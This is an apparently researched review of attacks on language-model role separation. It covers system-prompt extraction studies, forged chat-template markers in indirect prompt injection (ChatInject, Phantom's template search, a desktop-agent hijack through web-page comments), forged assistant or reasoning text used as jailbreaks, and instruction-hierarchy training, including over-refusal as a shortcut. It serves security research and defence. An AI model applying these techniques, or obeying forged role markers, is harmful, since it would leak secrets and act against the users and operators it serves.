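The most productive and least technical method is system prompt extraction, in which a user persuades a model to repeat or describe the instructions at the start of its input. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist, has collected prompts from many popular chatbots this way. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* puts the Claude prompt Johnson obtained in May 2025 at 16,739 words, compared with 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT.

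The *Washington Post* used Johnson's collection in May 2026 for an article that RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) attributes to Kevin Schaul. The prompts ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account of the article. Most of the instructions concerned the chatbot's personality or the company's policies. One told Claude never to reproduce song lyrics, and another told ChatGPT to avoid stock phrases such as "If you want".

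A hobbyist's successes don't show how often extraction works. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction on 41 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Twelve were closed models, 23 had open weights and six were community fine-tunes. An AI coding agent had 20 attempts per model and could choose from 28 strategies, half of which took several turns. Each strategy's score was its success rate so far plus √2 × √(ln N / n), where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number using that strategy. The second term grows while a strategy goes unused, so the agent kept trying strategies that had succeeded less often.

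The researchers report success on all 41 models, but they defined success as agreement between a model's answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between answers to repeated and differently worded requests. An average similarity of 0.7 or more counted as a successful extraction, so a model that made up the same answer every time could pass.

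Most of the extractions, however, recovered little detail. Only 2%, all from Grok, were verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, while 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles about being helpful and harmless. A model might have learned to describe itself this way during training, so the weakest results are poor evidence that a hidden prompt existed.

Zheng and colleagues had firmer evidence from a controlled test of four frontier models, where they knew the real prompts. The recovered prompts had an average similarity of 0.719 to the originals. An instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average only to 0.676, and similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. Describing the known extraction strategies to the model worked better, but the average was still 0.587. These scores measure similarity in meaning, not the share of words the agent recovered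 correctly.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026), a capture-the-flag study, used a stricter measure. The study gave each of 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to obtain the code through user messages. Only an answer with all 16 characters in order counted. The test software hid the code from the agent, so it could not use what it had learned from one model to guide another towards the answer.

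The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 82%. It failed on every attempt with 50 others, and the researchers discarded 17 that they could not test, such as models that produced only audio. Without those 17, the rate is about 86%. The agent also succeeded with four models released after the researchers had fixed the list. The models it succeeded with included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the weakness was not limited to small or obscure ones.

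These percentages show how many models failed at least once, not how often each attempt succeeded. They are also weak evidence of which technique works best. Of the 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, most often French, but the agent tried translation first and stopped testing a model once it had the code. It therefore tried translation on the whole catalogue and later techniques only on the models that remained.

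A captured code proves that text from the system prompt reached the user, which agreement between paraphrases cannot. But capturing 16 characters is much less than recovering a prompt of thousands of words. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a model might be less likely to reveal a password or a patient's records than a meaningless string, but they still advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts. They cite a larger study by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure, were vulnerable to extraction.

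### Checking a recovered prompt

The simplest check is to repeat the extraction in new sessions, preferably with different people making different requests, because a model that is making up its instructions will often change the details. Consistent results still don't show whether the text comes from a prompt or from training. Willison has followed one such case, in which a user extracted Claude's "soul document", a long text about the model's character. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and later published it. Claude had learned the text and was not reading it from a prompt.

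Models can also repeat false information consistently. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of their 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI. Six never gave the right answer, no matter how the agent asked. The researchers attribute this to training data that included other models' output. Such a model could recite another company's prompt.

Comparison with a published version is much stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.89 between the prompt they recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast and the one xAI had released, and 0.94 between the prompt they recovered for one of Claude Code's subagents and text from the program's installation package. At least one rule in Johnson's collection, a ban on mentioning goblins, also appears in the readable instructions for Codex.

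A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a published prompt may be only part of what the model receives. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes lists search results, stored memories and user settings among the additions for Claude. Copes also notes that the published prompts for Claude's Opus models have grown from a little over 300 words to more than 3,000. Johnson's extracted Claude prompt was several times longer than that, but it could still be genuine, because an extracted prompt can include the tool descriptions that Anthropic leaves out of the published version.

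Without a published version, outsiders can test whether the model's behaviour matches the recovered text. Willison's question about the date supported one line of the passage recovered from GPT-5 but left the rest unconfirmed. Outsiders can also check token counts. If a recovered passage has more tokens than the unexplained part of the bill, either the passage is wrong or the provider does not count all the text it inserts.

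### Why the role tokens stay hidden

Outsiders who recovered a complete and authentic system prompt would still not know the role tokens, because the template adds them around the prompt. A model asked for its instructions normally repeats the content or, in most of Zheng and colleagues' tests, paraphrases it.

The interface also removes evidence of the markers. OpenAI says that the formatting tokens of its GPT-5 models do not appear in the message content or in the log probabilities, which are optional data showing the probability the model assigned to each token. If a model generates a real end-of-message token, the software acts on it instead of displaying it. Carlini noticed the end-of-text token only because GPT-4 kept writing after it.

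A model might instead spell out a marker in ordinary characters. The user would see a plausible string, but could not tell whether the model had copied it from its input, learned it from a public document about another format or made it up. Even the correct characters would not reveal the marker's token ID, or confirm that the string has a reserved ID.

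## Can attackers forge role tokens they do not know?

Attackers who don't know a model's role tokens can't reliably copy them exactly, but they can use markers from a public format, which the model may treat like its own. This often worked in experiments on closed models from several companies, especially with templates from the same company's open-weight models. Attackers do better still when they can test many imitations on the target model.

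### Imitation markers in tool output

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) studies indirect prompt injection through tool results. In an ordinary attack, the attacker writes a demand to ignore earlier instructions, followed by a malicious task. The ChatInject attack keeps the same words but adds markers from a chat template, so that the demand looks like a system message and the task looks like a user message. If the model accepts the markers, text from a tool result, the role with the least authority, gains the authority of system and user messages.

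A longer version of the attack contains a fake conversation. For each malicious task, GPT-4.1 generated seven turns in which a user explains why the task is necessary and an assistant agrees to do it. An attacker who plants text in a web page normally can't persuade a model over several messages, because they can only write once. Forged markers let them write both sides of the conversation in advance.

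The researchers first used each model's own template to attack six open-weight models. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Z.AI's GLM-4.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and xAI's Grok-2. The tests came from InjecAgent and three of AgentDojo's simulated settings: banking, travel booking and the workplace chat service Slack.

Adding the markers raised the average attack success rate from about 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, and from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo. The markers helped the fake conversation even more, raising its success rate on InjecAgent from 7.7% to 52.3%. Against Kimi K2, however, the short version succeeded more often than the fake conversation on both benchmarks.

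Chang and colleagues also tried forging the markers that surround a tool call. On the five of six models that have such markers, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 34.6% to 43.4%, although the attacker did not name any real tool. Forged role markers also disrupted the users' own tasks. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of these tasks on AgentDojo under the plain-text attack, but only 35.0% with forged role markers.

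Grok-2 was the exception on InjecAgent, where its own template made almost no difference. The researchers point out that this template separates roles with little more than a light divider. Weak markers may give an attacker less to copy. However, the template still tripled the attack success rate against Grok-2 on AgentDojo.

### Templates from public relatives

The researchers had no template to copy for the three closed models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they used the templates of the six open-weight models and of Google's Gemma 3. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for plain text, the template of the public model most closely related to the target, and the best of the other six templates.

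| Target and relative | InjecAgent: plain | Relative | Best other | AgentDojo: plain | Relative | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (gpt-oss) | 9.6 | 23.6 | 31.7 (Qwen3) | 6.4 | 40.1 | 31.4 (Kimi K2) |
| Grok-3 (Grok-2) | 2.3 | 19.7 | 50.9 (Gemma 3) | 8.2 | 37.0 | 33.2 (Qwen3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Gemma 3) | 1.4 | 20.2 | 27.4 (Qwen3) | 8.2 | 10.3 | 10.1 (Qwen3) |

In every case, a related model's template worked better than plain text. With the gpt-oss template, the attack success rate against GPT-4o more than doubled on InjecAgent and rose sixfold on AgentDojo. Grok-3 was also much more vulnerable to attacks using the Grok-2 template on both benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro became clearly more vulnerable on InjecAgent, but on AgentDojo the success rate rose by only about two percentage points.

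Chang and colleagues conclude that many closed models probably use templates similar to those of popular open ones. They support this by comparing public templates. They joined each model's role markers into one string, ran it through a smaller model from the target's family, and averaged the internal vectors into one vector per template. The closer two templates' vectors were, the better an attack with one tended to work on a model trained with the other. On AgentDojo, attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 47.0% of the time with the similar Kimi K2 template and 19.2% of the time with the dissimilar Grok-2 template.

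The closed-model results only partly fit this explanation. If a template's success rate showed how close it was to the hidden one, both benchmarks should point to the same template. For Grok-3, AgentDojo points to Grok-2's template, while InjecAgent points strongly to Gemma 3's. For all three models, the most successful template on InjecAgent did not come from a related model.

Another possible explanation is that closed models have learned to recognise public formats from their training data. Qwen3 uses the markers of ChatML, a popular format, so examples of them are common online. A model could treat these markers as signs of a new message even if its own provider no longer used them. The experiments cannot distinguish this from a real resemblance between the templates, but the attacker doesn't need to know which is right.

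Closed models were generally better at completing the user's task under attack. To see whether system prompts might explain this, Chang and colleagues gave Claude's system prompt to Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, which they could do only because Anthropic had published it. Qwen3 then completed slightly more of the users' tasks and GLM-4.5 slightly fewer, so the prompt was not an obvious cause.

### What knowing the format is worth

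We can use the six open-weight models to estimate how much protection secrecy could give. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K2's template secret, an attacker would have had to use plain text or another model's template. Chang and colleagues measured how well both work. The gap between those results and the result with Kimi K2's own template shows roughly how much less effective the attack would be.

The table applies this reasoning to all six models on InjecAgent. The column for other templates gives the average result across every template that did not belong to the target, and the last column gives the most successful of them.

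| Target | Plain text | Own template | Other templates | Best other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.6 | 39.4 | 10.1 | 35.8 (Kimi K2) |
| gpt-oss | 0.2 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 (Gemma 3) |
| Llama 4 | 50.1 | 79.3 | 24.9 | 40.5 (Gemma 3) |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 (gpt-oss) |
| Kimi K2 | 15.6 | 67.3 | 26.1 | 53.7 (Qwen3) |
| Grok-2 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 12.8 (Qwen3) |
| Average | 15.2 | 45.7 | 11.3 | 23.9 |

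An attacker who picked a wrong template at random would succeed about 11% of the time, which is worse than using no markers. Knowing the right template would raise that rate by about 34 percentage points. On AgentDojo, attacks succeed on average about 32% of the time with the model's own template, 9% with another model's and 5% with plain text, so the right template would add about 24 points over a wrong one.

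An attacker who doesn't know the real template would lose less if they could try plain text and other templates on each model and keep whichever works best. Their average success rate would be about 26% on InjecAgent and 16% on AgentDojo. Knowing the real template would add about 20 and 17 percentage points, respectively.

The value of secrecy also varies greatly between formats. GLM-4.5 obeyed forged messages 57.2% of the time when they used its own template, and at most 0.3% of the time when they used another model's. If its format had been secret, these public templates would have been nearly useless against it. The same is true of gpt-oss on InjecAgent. Secrecy would protect Kimi K2 far less, because Qwen3's template achieved four-fifths of the success rate of Kimi K2's own. A secret format therefore gives much less protection if it resembles a public one that attackers can download.

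These figures probably overstate how much secrecy adds to a service that already encodes user text correctly. The models ran on commercial hosts, so the success of a model's own template depends partly on whether the host converted typed markers into reserved token IDs. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, including those on GLM-4.5, encoding typed markers as ordinary text was enough to greatly weaken them, so a provider could publish its format and still get much of the protection. Secrecy might still help a provider that encodes text this way, because the alternative spellings that Zhan and colleagues used to get around this defence started from known markers.

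Nobody outside OpenAI, xAI or Google can make the same calculation for the three closed models, because it requires a test with the real template. Attacks using templates from related models succeeded on average about 21% of the time on InjecAgent and 29% on AgentDojo. If the real templates would have raised success to 60%, secrecy was still blocking many attacks, but if they would have achieved only 30%, it was blocking very few on AgentDojo.

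### Several templates at once

An attacker who plants text in a web page may not know which company's model will read it. Chang and colleagues developed a mixture of templates for this case. Wherever the forged message needs a system, user or assistant marker, the attacker writes six different models' versions of that marker one after another, hoping that one belongs to the model that reads the page.

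In tests on Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4, using AgentDojo and five random orderings, mixtures of templates beat plain text on all three models. They were also more consistent than a single template chosen at random, which worked very well when it was the target's own and much less well otherwise. Models seemed to react most to the first template, so mixtures worked best when they began with the target's own template, followed by the most similar ones.

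However, every mixture included the target's own template. The experiment therefore shows that a correct marker still works among incorrect ones, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which open-weight model they are targeting. It doesn't show that a mixture works without the real format, as it would have to if the format were secret. A mixture gives the attacker six chances to include something close to a hidden template, but the single-template results suggest that this would achieve little against a format as distinctive as GLM-4.5's.

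An attacker who gets a marker slightly wrong may still succeed, provided that the error leaves most of the tokens recognisable. When the researchers randomly removed, replaced or inserted characters in 10% of each template, the attacks still beat plain text on all three models. The advantage disappeared when they replaced letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets. A person would see almost the same marker in both cases, but the lookalike characters produce very different tokens.

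### Trial and error

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced guessing with a search. Its program, Phantom, attacks agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Phantom has no access to the target's format, but it can send queries and receive the answers.

Phantom's templates consist of three strings. The first ends the tool result and opens a fake assistant reply. The second ends that reply and opens a fake user request, and the third ends the request. An agent that accepts all three will treat the malicious task as the user's next message.

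The researchers started with 78 public templates and had language models rewrite them into 3,833 variants. They then automatically changed the spacing, capital letters, brackets and character encoding until they had more than 20,000. They trained a small language model to compress each template into a short list of numbers and rebuild the template from that list. Similar templates receive similar numbers, so the program can move gradually from one promising template to others like it.

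Phantom uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which template to test next. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts how well untested templates might work. Phantom then looks for the template with the highest expected improvement, E[max(f(z) − f*, 0)], where f(z) is the success rate of template z and f* is the best rate found so far.

For example, suppose the best template so far succeeds 60% of the time. A candidate certain to reach 62% has an expected improvement of two points. A riskier candidate with a one-in-five chance of reaching 80%, and otherwise no chance of beating 60%, has an expected improvement of four points (0.2 × 20). Phantom would test the riskier one, so it keeps exploring unusual formats. It ran for 100 rounds in the main experiments.

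The researchers also designed a harmless test that uses fewer queries. They told the model to number its replies and let it give reply 1. The forged text then contained a fake reply 2. If the model numbered its next answer 3 rather than 2, it had accepted the forged reply as its own. In AgentDojo's Workspace setting, this test used about a third of the tokens of the full search, and the templates chosen with it worked nearly as well on most models. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, where the success rate fell from 73% to 35%.

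Phantom succeeded 79.76% of the time on average across the four AgentDojo settings. Deng and colleagues describe this as the result for seven closed agents, but their model-by-model figures show that the average also includes an eighth agent, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. Without it, the average is 78.0%.

The strongest plain-text attack averaged 39.9%, while unmodified public templates from each target's open-weight family averaged 54.1%. Borrowing a template thus added 14 points, and the search added another 26. The search requires many queries. In the Workspace setting, the full search used about 184 million tokens, and a provider that limits or monitors queries might notice it. The 78% rate applies to an attacker who can practise on the target first, whereas someone with one chance to edit a web page should expect a result closer to 54%.

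The effect also differed sharply between models. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the plain-text attack succeeded 3.5% of the time and Phantom 90.7%. Against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 36.5% and 38.8%. Low success with plain text therefore did not predict how a model would respond to forged messages. Most of these tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on for Qwen-Flash, Phantom did better in three of the four settings.

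To find out which template features matter, Deng and colleagues altered the markers in successful attacks on the open-weight Qwen3-8B. Splitting each marker into ordinary tokens made almost no difference to the probability that the model would start the attacker's tool call. Removing the brackets around the markers reduced that probability from 100% to 0.05%. They conclude that the attack relies on a general, tag-like structure rather than particular reserved tokens. That would weaken the case for secrecy, but Qwen3-8B was the exception in Zhan and colleagues' tests, where other models depended much more on reserved IDs.

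The researchers also tried Phantom on commercial products. They tested 942 agents inside one large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities, which let attackers run commands, extract private data or trap an agent in endless tool calls. In one case, they put a forged conversation in the comments of a public web page. When AgentBay, an Alibaba Cloud product that operates a remote desktop, read the page to summarise it, the researchers gained full control of the desktop. According to Deng and colleagues, the vendors confirmed the vulnerabilities. Even if each vulnerability was in a different agent, only about 7% of the agents tested were affected, far below the rate on AgentDojo. The tests are good evidence that the attack works outside a benchmark, but not that it works on most products.

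Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TemplateFuzz*, used a search of this kind to find jailbreaks. Attackers can edit the real template of an open-weight model but not that of a commercial service. For commercial services, the researchers therefore altered the templates of related open-weight models and typed the results into their prompts. They ran 50 rounds on each of five models, using a sample of 100 harmful questions.

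Shen and colleagues report an average success rate of 90% across five models, counting a question as answered if any of the five best templates worked. The best single template for each model averaged 63%. They describe two of the models, both from DeepSeek, as open-source. On the other three, the best single template worked 55% of the time for GPT-4, 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40% for Qwen-Plus.

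Shen and colleagues call this study preliminary, and it is weaker evidence about hidden formats than ChatInject or Phantom. Their program changed the wording of the system message and the opening of the reply as well as the markers. Without a test of the same wording without markers, it is impossible to tell how much the borrowed format contributed.

### Roles without tokens

These results are consistent with *MetaBreak*, which concludes that attackers cannot feasibly inject special tokens directly into a chatbot built on a closed model, because they do not know the tokens. That conclusion covers real tokens, while ChatInject and Phantom rely on imitations. A closed model can follow an imitation without receiving any of its own role tokens from the attacker.

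The jailbreak in *MetaBreak* needed special tokens that were right or very nearly right. It makes part of the user's message look like an answer in which the model has already agreed to help. On four open-weight models, it succeeded 62.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the special tokens with random ordinary ones, the rate fell to 28.6%, about the same as asking the harmful question directly.

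To get round filters that remove special tokens, the researchers looked for ordinary tokens that a model would treat similarly. They chose the one whose learned vector v₂ had the smallest distance ‖v₁ − v₂‖ from the special token's vector v₁. The best substitutes worked about as well as the originals, but slightly less similar ones could be much less effective. On Microsoft's Phi-4, a drop in similarity from 83.1% to 77.1% cut the success rate by 33.9 points.

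This calculation requires the model's token vectors, which are among the parameters that providers of closed models do not release. Without these vectors, attackers cannot use the method, even if the provider publishes the characters and IDs of every role token. A provider could therefore disclose its prompt format without giving attackers this tool.

Attackers who do not know the role tokens can still use them through a programming interface. They can write messages that agree to a harmful request and label them as the assistant's. The provider's software then adds the real assistant tokens, so the model receives text it did not generate, marked as its own.

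The researchers tested forged assistant messages on 440 unsafe requests. GPT-4.1 complied with 23.4% of the requests when asked directly and 55.5% under the attack. For Claude Opus 4, the rate rose from 23.6% to 59.1%. An automated judge scored the answers, and it was wrong 16% to 20% of the time in the sample of *MetaBreak* verdicts that the researchers checked. Rewriting the requests to be more persuasive worked better than forged messages on GPT-4.1 (67.5%) but worse on Claude Opus 4 (38.4%).

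Providers can limit this attack. For example, Anthropic's ban on prefilled answers in newer Claude models would stop some versions of it. But an application has to send the assistant's earlier messages to continue a conversation, so a provider that accepts conversation histories from developers must either trust those messages or verify that the model wrote them.

The interface route does not help an attacker who can only edit a web page or send an email, because the application labels that text as tool output. Attackers using indirect injection still depend on imitation markers, and this is the only case where keeping the format secret could make a difference.

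### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since replaced all of their closed models in these four studies. ChatInject's closed targets were GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, MetaBreak used GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and TemplateFuzz included models as old as GPT-4. The most recent closed models were Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Max, in the Phantom tests. The exact success rates are weak evidence about current products, because providers may have changed their formats, filters or model training.

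Newer models were no safer than older ones in these studies. Phantom succeeded more often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, and far more often against Gemini 3 Flash than against its predecessor. Deng and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better also follow forged ones better, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. Edelman and colleagues' later results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the weakness persists beyond the models tested in these studies.

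## Do role tokens decide which text the model obeys?

Role tokens influence which text a model obeys, but they don't fully determine it. Models also use a text's style and its position in the sequence to infer where it came from, and these cues can outweigh the role tokens when the two conflict.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model mistakes text from one source for text from another. To study it, they used classifiers called probes to measure which role a model internally assigns to text. The probes predict the role from hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes each token.

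A probe trained on ordinary conversations could score well by recognising style. To avoid this, the researchers made five copies of each of 250 passages of ordinary text and wrapped each copy in the tags for a different role: system, user, assistant, tool or chain of thought. Here a tag is everything the template requires at the start or end of a message, including role tokens, role names and line breaks. The five copies of a passage contain the same words, so the probe can learn only the effect of the tags.

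For a hidden state h, the probe gives each role r a probability proportional to exp(w_r · h + b_r), where training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the chain-of-thought role "CoTness", and the others "Userness", "Toolness" and so on.

They first applied the probe to a short gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside one pair of user tags. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, of the role that matches each text's style.

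| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| User's messages | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Assistant's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |

The reasoning still scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. If the tags determined the model's internal role, the first and last rows should fall to nearly zero in the final column.

This was a single conversation, but a larger test gave similar results. The researchers put 200 conversations inside tool tags and ran them through four open-weight models. Text written by users still scored 76% to 88% Userness, only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than with the correct tags.

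Tags still have some effect. The probes work because tags detectably change the hidden states when the wording gives no clue to the role. When tags and style indicated different roles, style outweighed the tags, and an attacker can create that mismatch by writing a web page in the style of a user's message.

### From style to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether style also changes behaviour by placing text that resembles the model's own reasoning in a user message or tool result. The model may then treat that text as a conclusion it has already reached. On 313 harmful requests, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models. Direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time.

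The researchers then had another model rewrite the forged reasoning in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure reduced it to 26%, and replacing only one characteristic two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. Rewriting might also have made the argument less persuasive, but persuasion seems to have mattered little, since absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones.

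The probe readings changed in the same direction. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness before the rewrite and 29% after it, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning.

A second experiment tested ordinary prompt injection. Ye and colleagues took one command to upload a file of secrets and put it in 212 frames. Some stated that the text came from the user, others imitated chat markers from other models, and the controls gave no role. In 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, the researchers measured the Userness of the command before the model responded, then grouped the attempts from lowest to highest Userness. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

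Frames that name the user might simply be better attacks, so the researchers also fitted a regression that took the stated role into account:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84u − 0.64t

Here p is the probability of success and U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable u is 1 if the frame presents the command as the user's text, and t is 1 if the frame presents it as tool output. For a command presented as tool output, raising Userness from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the predicted success rate from 10% to 55%.

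This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the attack, but not that the measured signal causes the model to obey. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this difference directly by asking small open-weight models either to carry out a command or to summarise a note containing the same command. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.924, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Quotation marks and other surface features could not explain the result.

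Yu and colleagues then replaced the hidden state's component along this instruction-or-data direction with the corresponding component from another prompt. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool Qwen chose, but in layers 18 to 22 it changed 82% to 98% of choices. The role was therefore readable in earlier layers than those where changing the signal had much effect on the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues took their main readings from the middle layers, so some of what they measured may accompany the cause of the model's behaviour without being part of it. Their rewriting experiment is stronger causal evidence because they changed the attack text and observed the result.

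The probes are also imperfect predictors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested an exploratory version adapted to attacks in user messages, which produced AUROCs from 0.631 to 0.822 on a Qwen and a Gemma model.

Some failures do not involve role confusion, so better recognition of roles would not prevent them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a model whose system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. The model correctly identified this instruction in its reasoning, but its answer rewrote the system prompt as pseudocode that included the secret code.

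### Shortcuts in place of roles

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest why models rely on cues other than role tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message set a task and the user message was ambiguous. In one example, the task was to classify a question as asking for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user wrote, "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was "Hypothetical", because the model was meant to classify the question, not answer it.

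The training data contained no attacks, so the model could not learn to recognise their typical wording. Wang and colleagues then tested the model as a password checker that users tried to trick. On one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, training raised the share the model resisted from 4% to 33%.

The researchers examined the failures and found that the model obeyed a user who asked it to check a sentence's grammar, a type of task that had appeared in system messages during training. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the answers stayed largely the same. The model had learned to obey certain kinds of task whether they appeared in the system message or the user message. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to the extraction attacks to 96%.

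The improved model had learned another shortcut, which was to treat the text nearest the start as the system's instruction and give later system text no more authority than the user's. When the researchers put general remarks before the main instruction in the system message, accuracy on one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Accuracy also fell when they inserted empty tokens or changed only the position numbers the model receives with its tokens.

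Ye and colleagues found a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the start of a sequence scored nearly 100% on their measure of the system role, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at token 100 scored 5%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a few role tokens at the message boundaries are too weak a signal. Pretraining gives the model many examples of text beginnings but few of chat markers, so it has more opportunity to learn about position.

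### Swapping instructions between roles

If roles worked as intended, moving an instruction from the user message to the system message would give it more authority. Ye and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, in which this change often didn't affect the output. These results alone can't show whether the models failed to recognise the role or recognised it and ignored it.

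Ye and colleagues applied their probes to 160 conflicts between system and user instructions. The ratio of the system score to the user score predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. Role recognition therefore explains some of the failures, but far from all.

Training can even make the role matter less. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's original instruction-hierarchy work. They tested the model before and after with system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and added an instruction to ignore those limits. Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 74% to 99.2% when the added instruction was in the system message, and barely changed it, from 100% to 99.8%, when the instruction was in the user message.

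The trained model looks safer in tests that include only attacks by users. But it also ignored a change in the system message that the operator was entitled to make. It had apparently learned to reject a suspicious phrase regardless of who wrote it.

### Newer hierarchy training

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding method to train GPT-5 Mini to obey simple rules in a higher-priority role, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model wrote the lower-priority message, tested it on GPT-5 Mini during training and revised it. A short Python program then checked whether the answer obeyed the rule, so the reward did not depend on another model's judgement.

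Training raised the model's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid testers, who could refine their attacks, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The trained model also better resisted attacks that used a fake system message, the kind of forgery that role tokens are supposed to prevent.

However, the training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer instructions, where it scored 86% before and after. Its win rate against the older o1 in a comparison of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

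OpenAI lists shortcuts, particularly refusing everything, among the main pitfalls of this training. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and penalised the model for refusing them. But they put the adversarial text only in lower roles, the design Wang and colleagues had criticised. The model became harder to attack, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from recognising roles.

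Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, removed one of these shortcuts. They wrote pairs of text-processing instructions, each of which applied to the message containing the other. For example, the system message asked the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asked it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct answer was the user's message inside tags. They also swapped the instructions between roles, which made the other task the correct one, so the model could not tell from the kind of task which instruction to follow.

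Chen and colleagues measured conflict resistance, the model's score with conflicting instructions divided by its score on the same task without a conflict. Training on 9,544 pairs raised it by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, on benchmarks that included prompt injections in tool results. Average performance without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma. The system message presumably still came first in every pair, so the models could still have used position as a shortcut. The researchers did not test attacks designed to beat the trained models.

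Another approach trains models to reason about the instruction hierarchy before answering. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports an improvement of about 20 percentage points when instructions conflict, and attack success rates up to 20 points lower. Guo and colleagues say the method uses fixed attack texts and is more likely to teach a model to refuse too much.

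Training a model against attacks that exploit one cue can leave it vulnerable to attacks that exploit another. In a simplified model, Edelman and colleagues found that training against attacks based on content, such as the style of a user's message, made the model increasingly vulnerable to fake message boundaries. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against content-based attacks also failed to stop fake-boundary attacks. This may explain why a recent model can resist many familiar injections but still accept a forged user message.

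### Marking the role of every token

With role tokens, the model has to carry the role forward from the edge of a message to the rest of the text. Some researchers have tried marking every token instead. With role embeddings, the model adds a learned vector for the role to each token's own vector:

x = e(token) + r(role)

In one design, the word "delete" enters the model as different numbers depending on whether it came from the user or a tool. Edelman and colleagues describe other designs that put gaps between the positions of different messages or process each role in a separate stream.

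Wang and colleagues tested adding a gap between the position numbers of the system and user messages. A model normally numbers tokens consecutively, so if the system message ends at position 8, the user message begins at 9. With a gap of 512, it begins at 521. The order within each message stays the same, but the gap clearly separates the user tokens from the system tokens.

Without the swapped training examples, the method raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma. Llama's resistance to another set of attacks fell from 90% to 85%, and its accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by only one or two points. Training the vectors of the role tokens raised Llama's resistance to the extraction attacks only from 33% to 35%.

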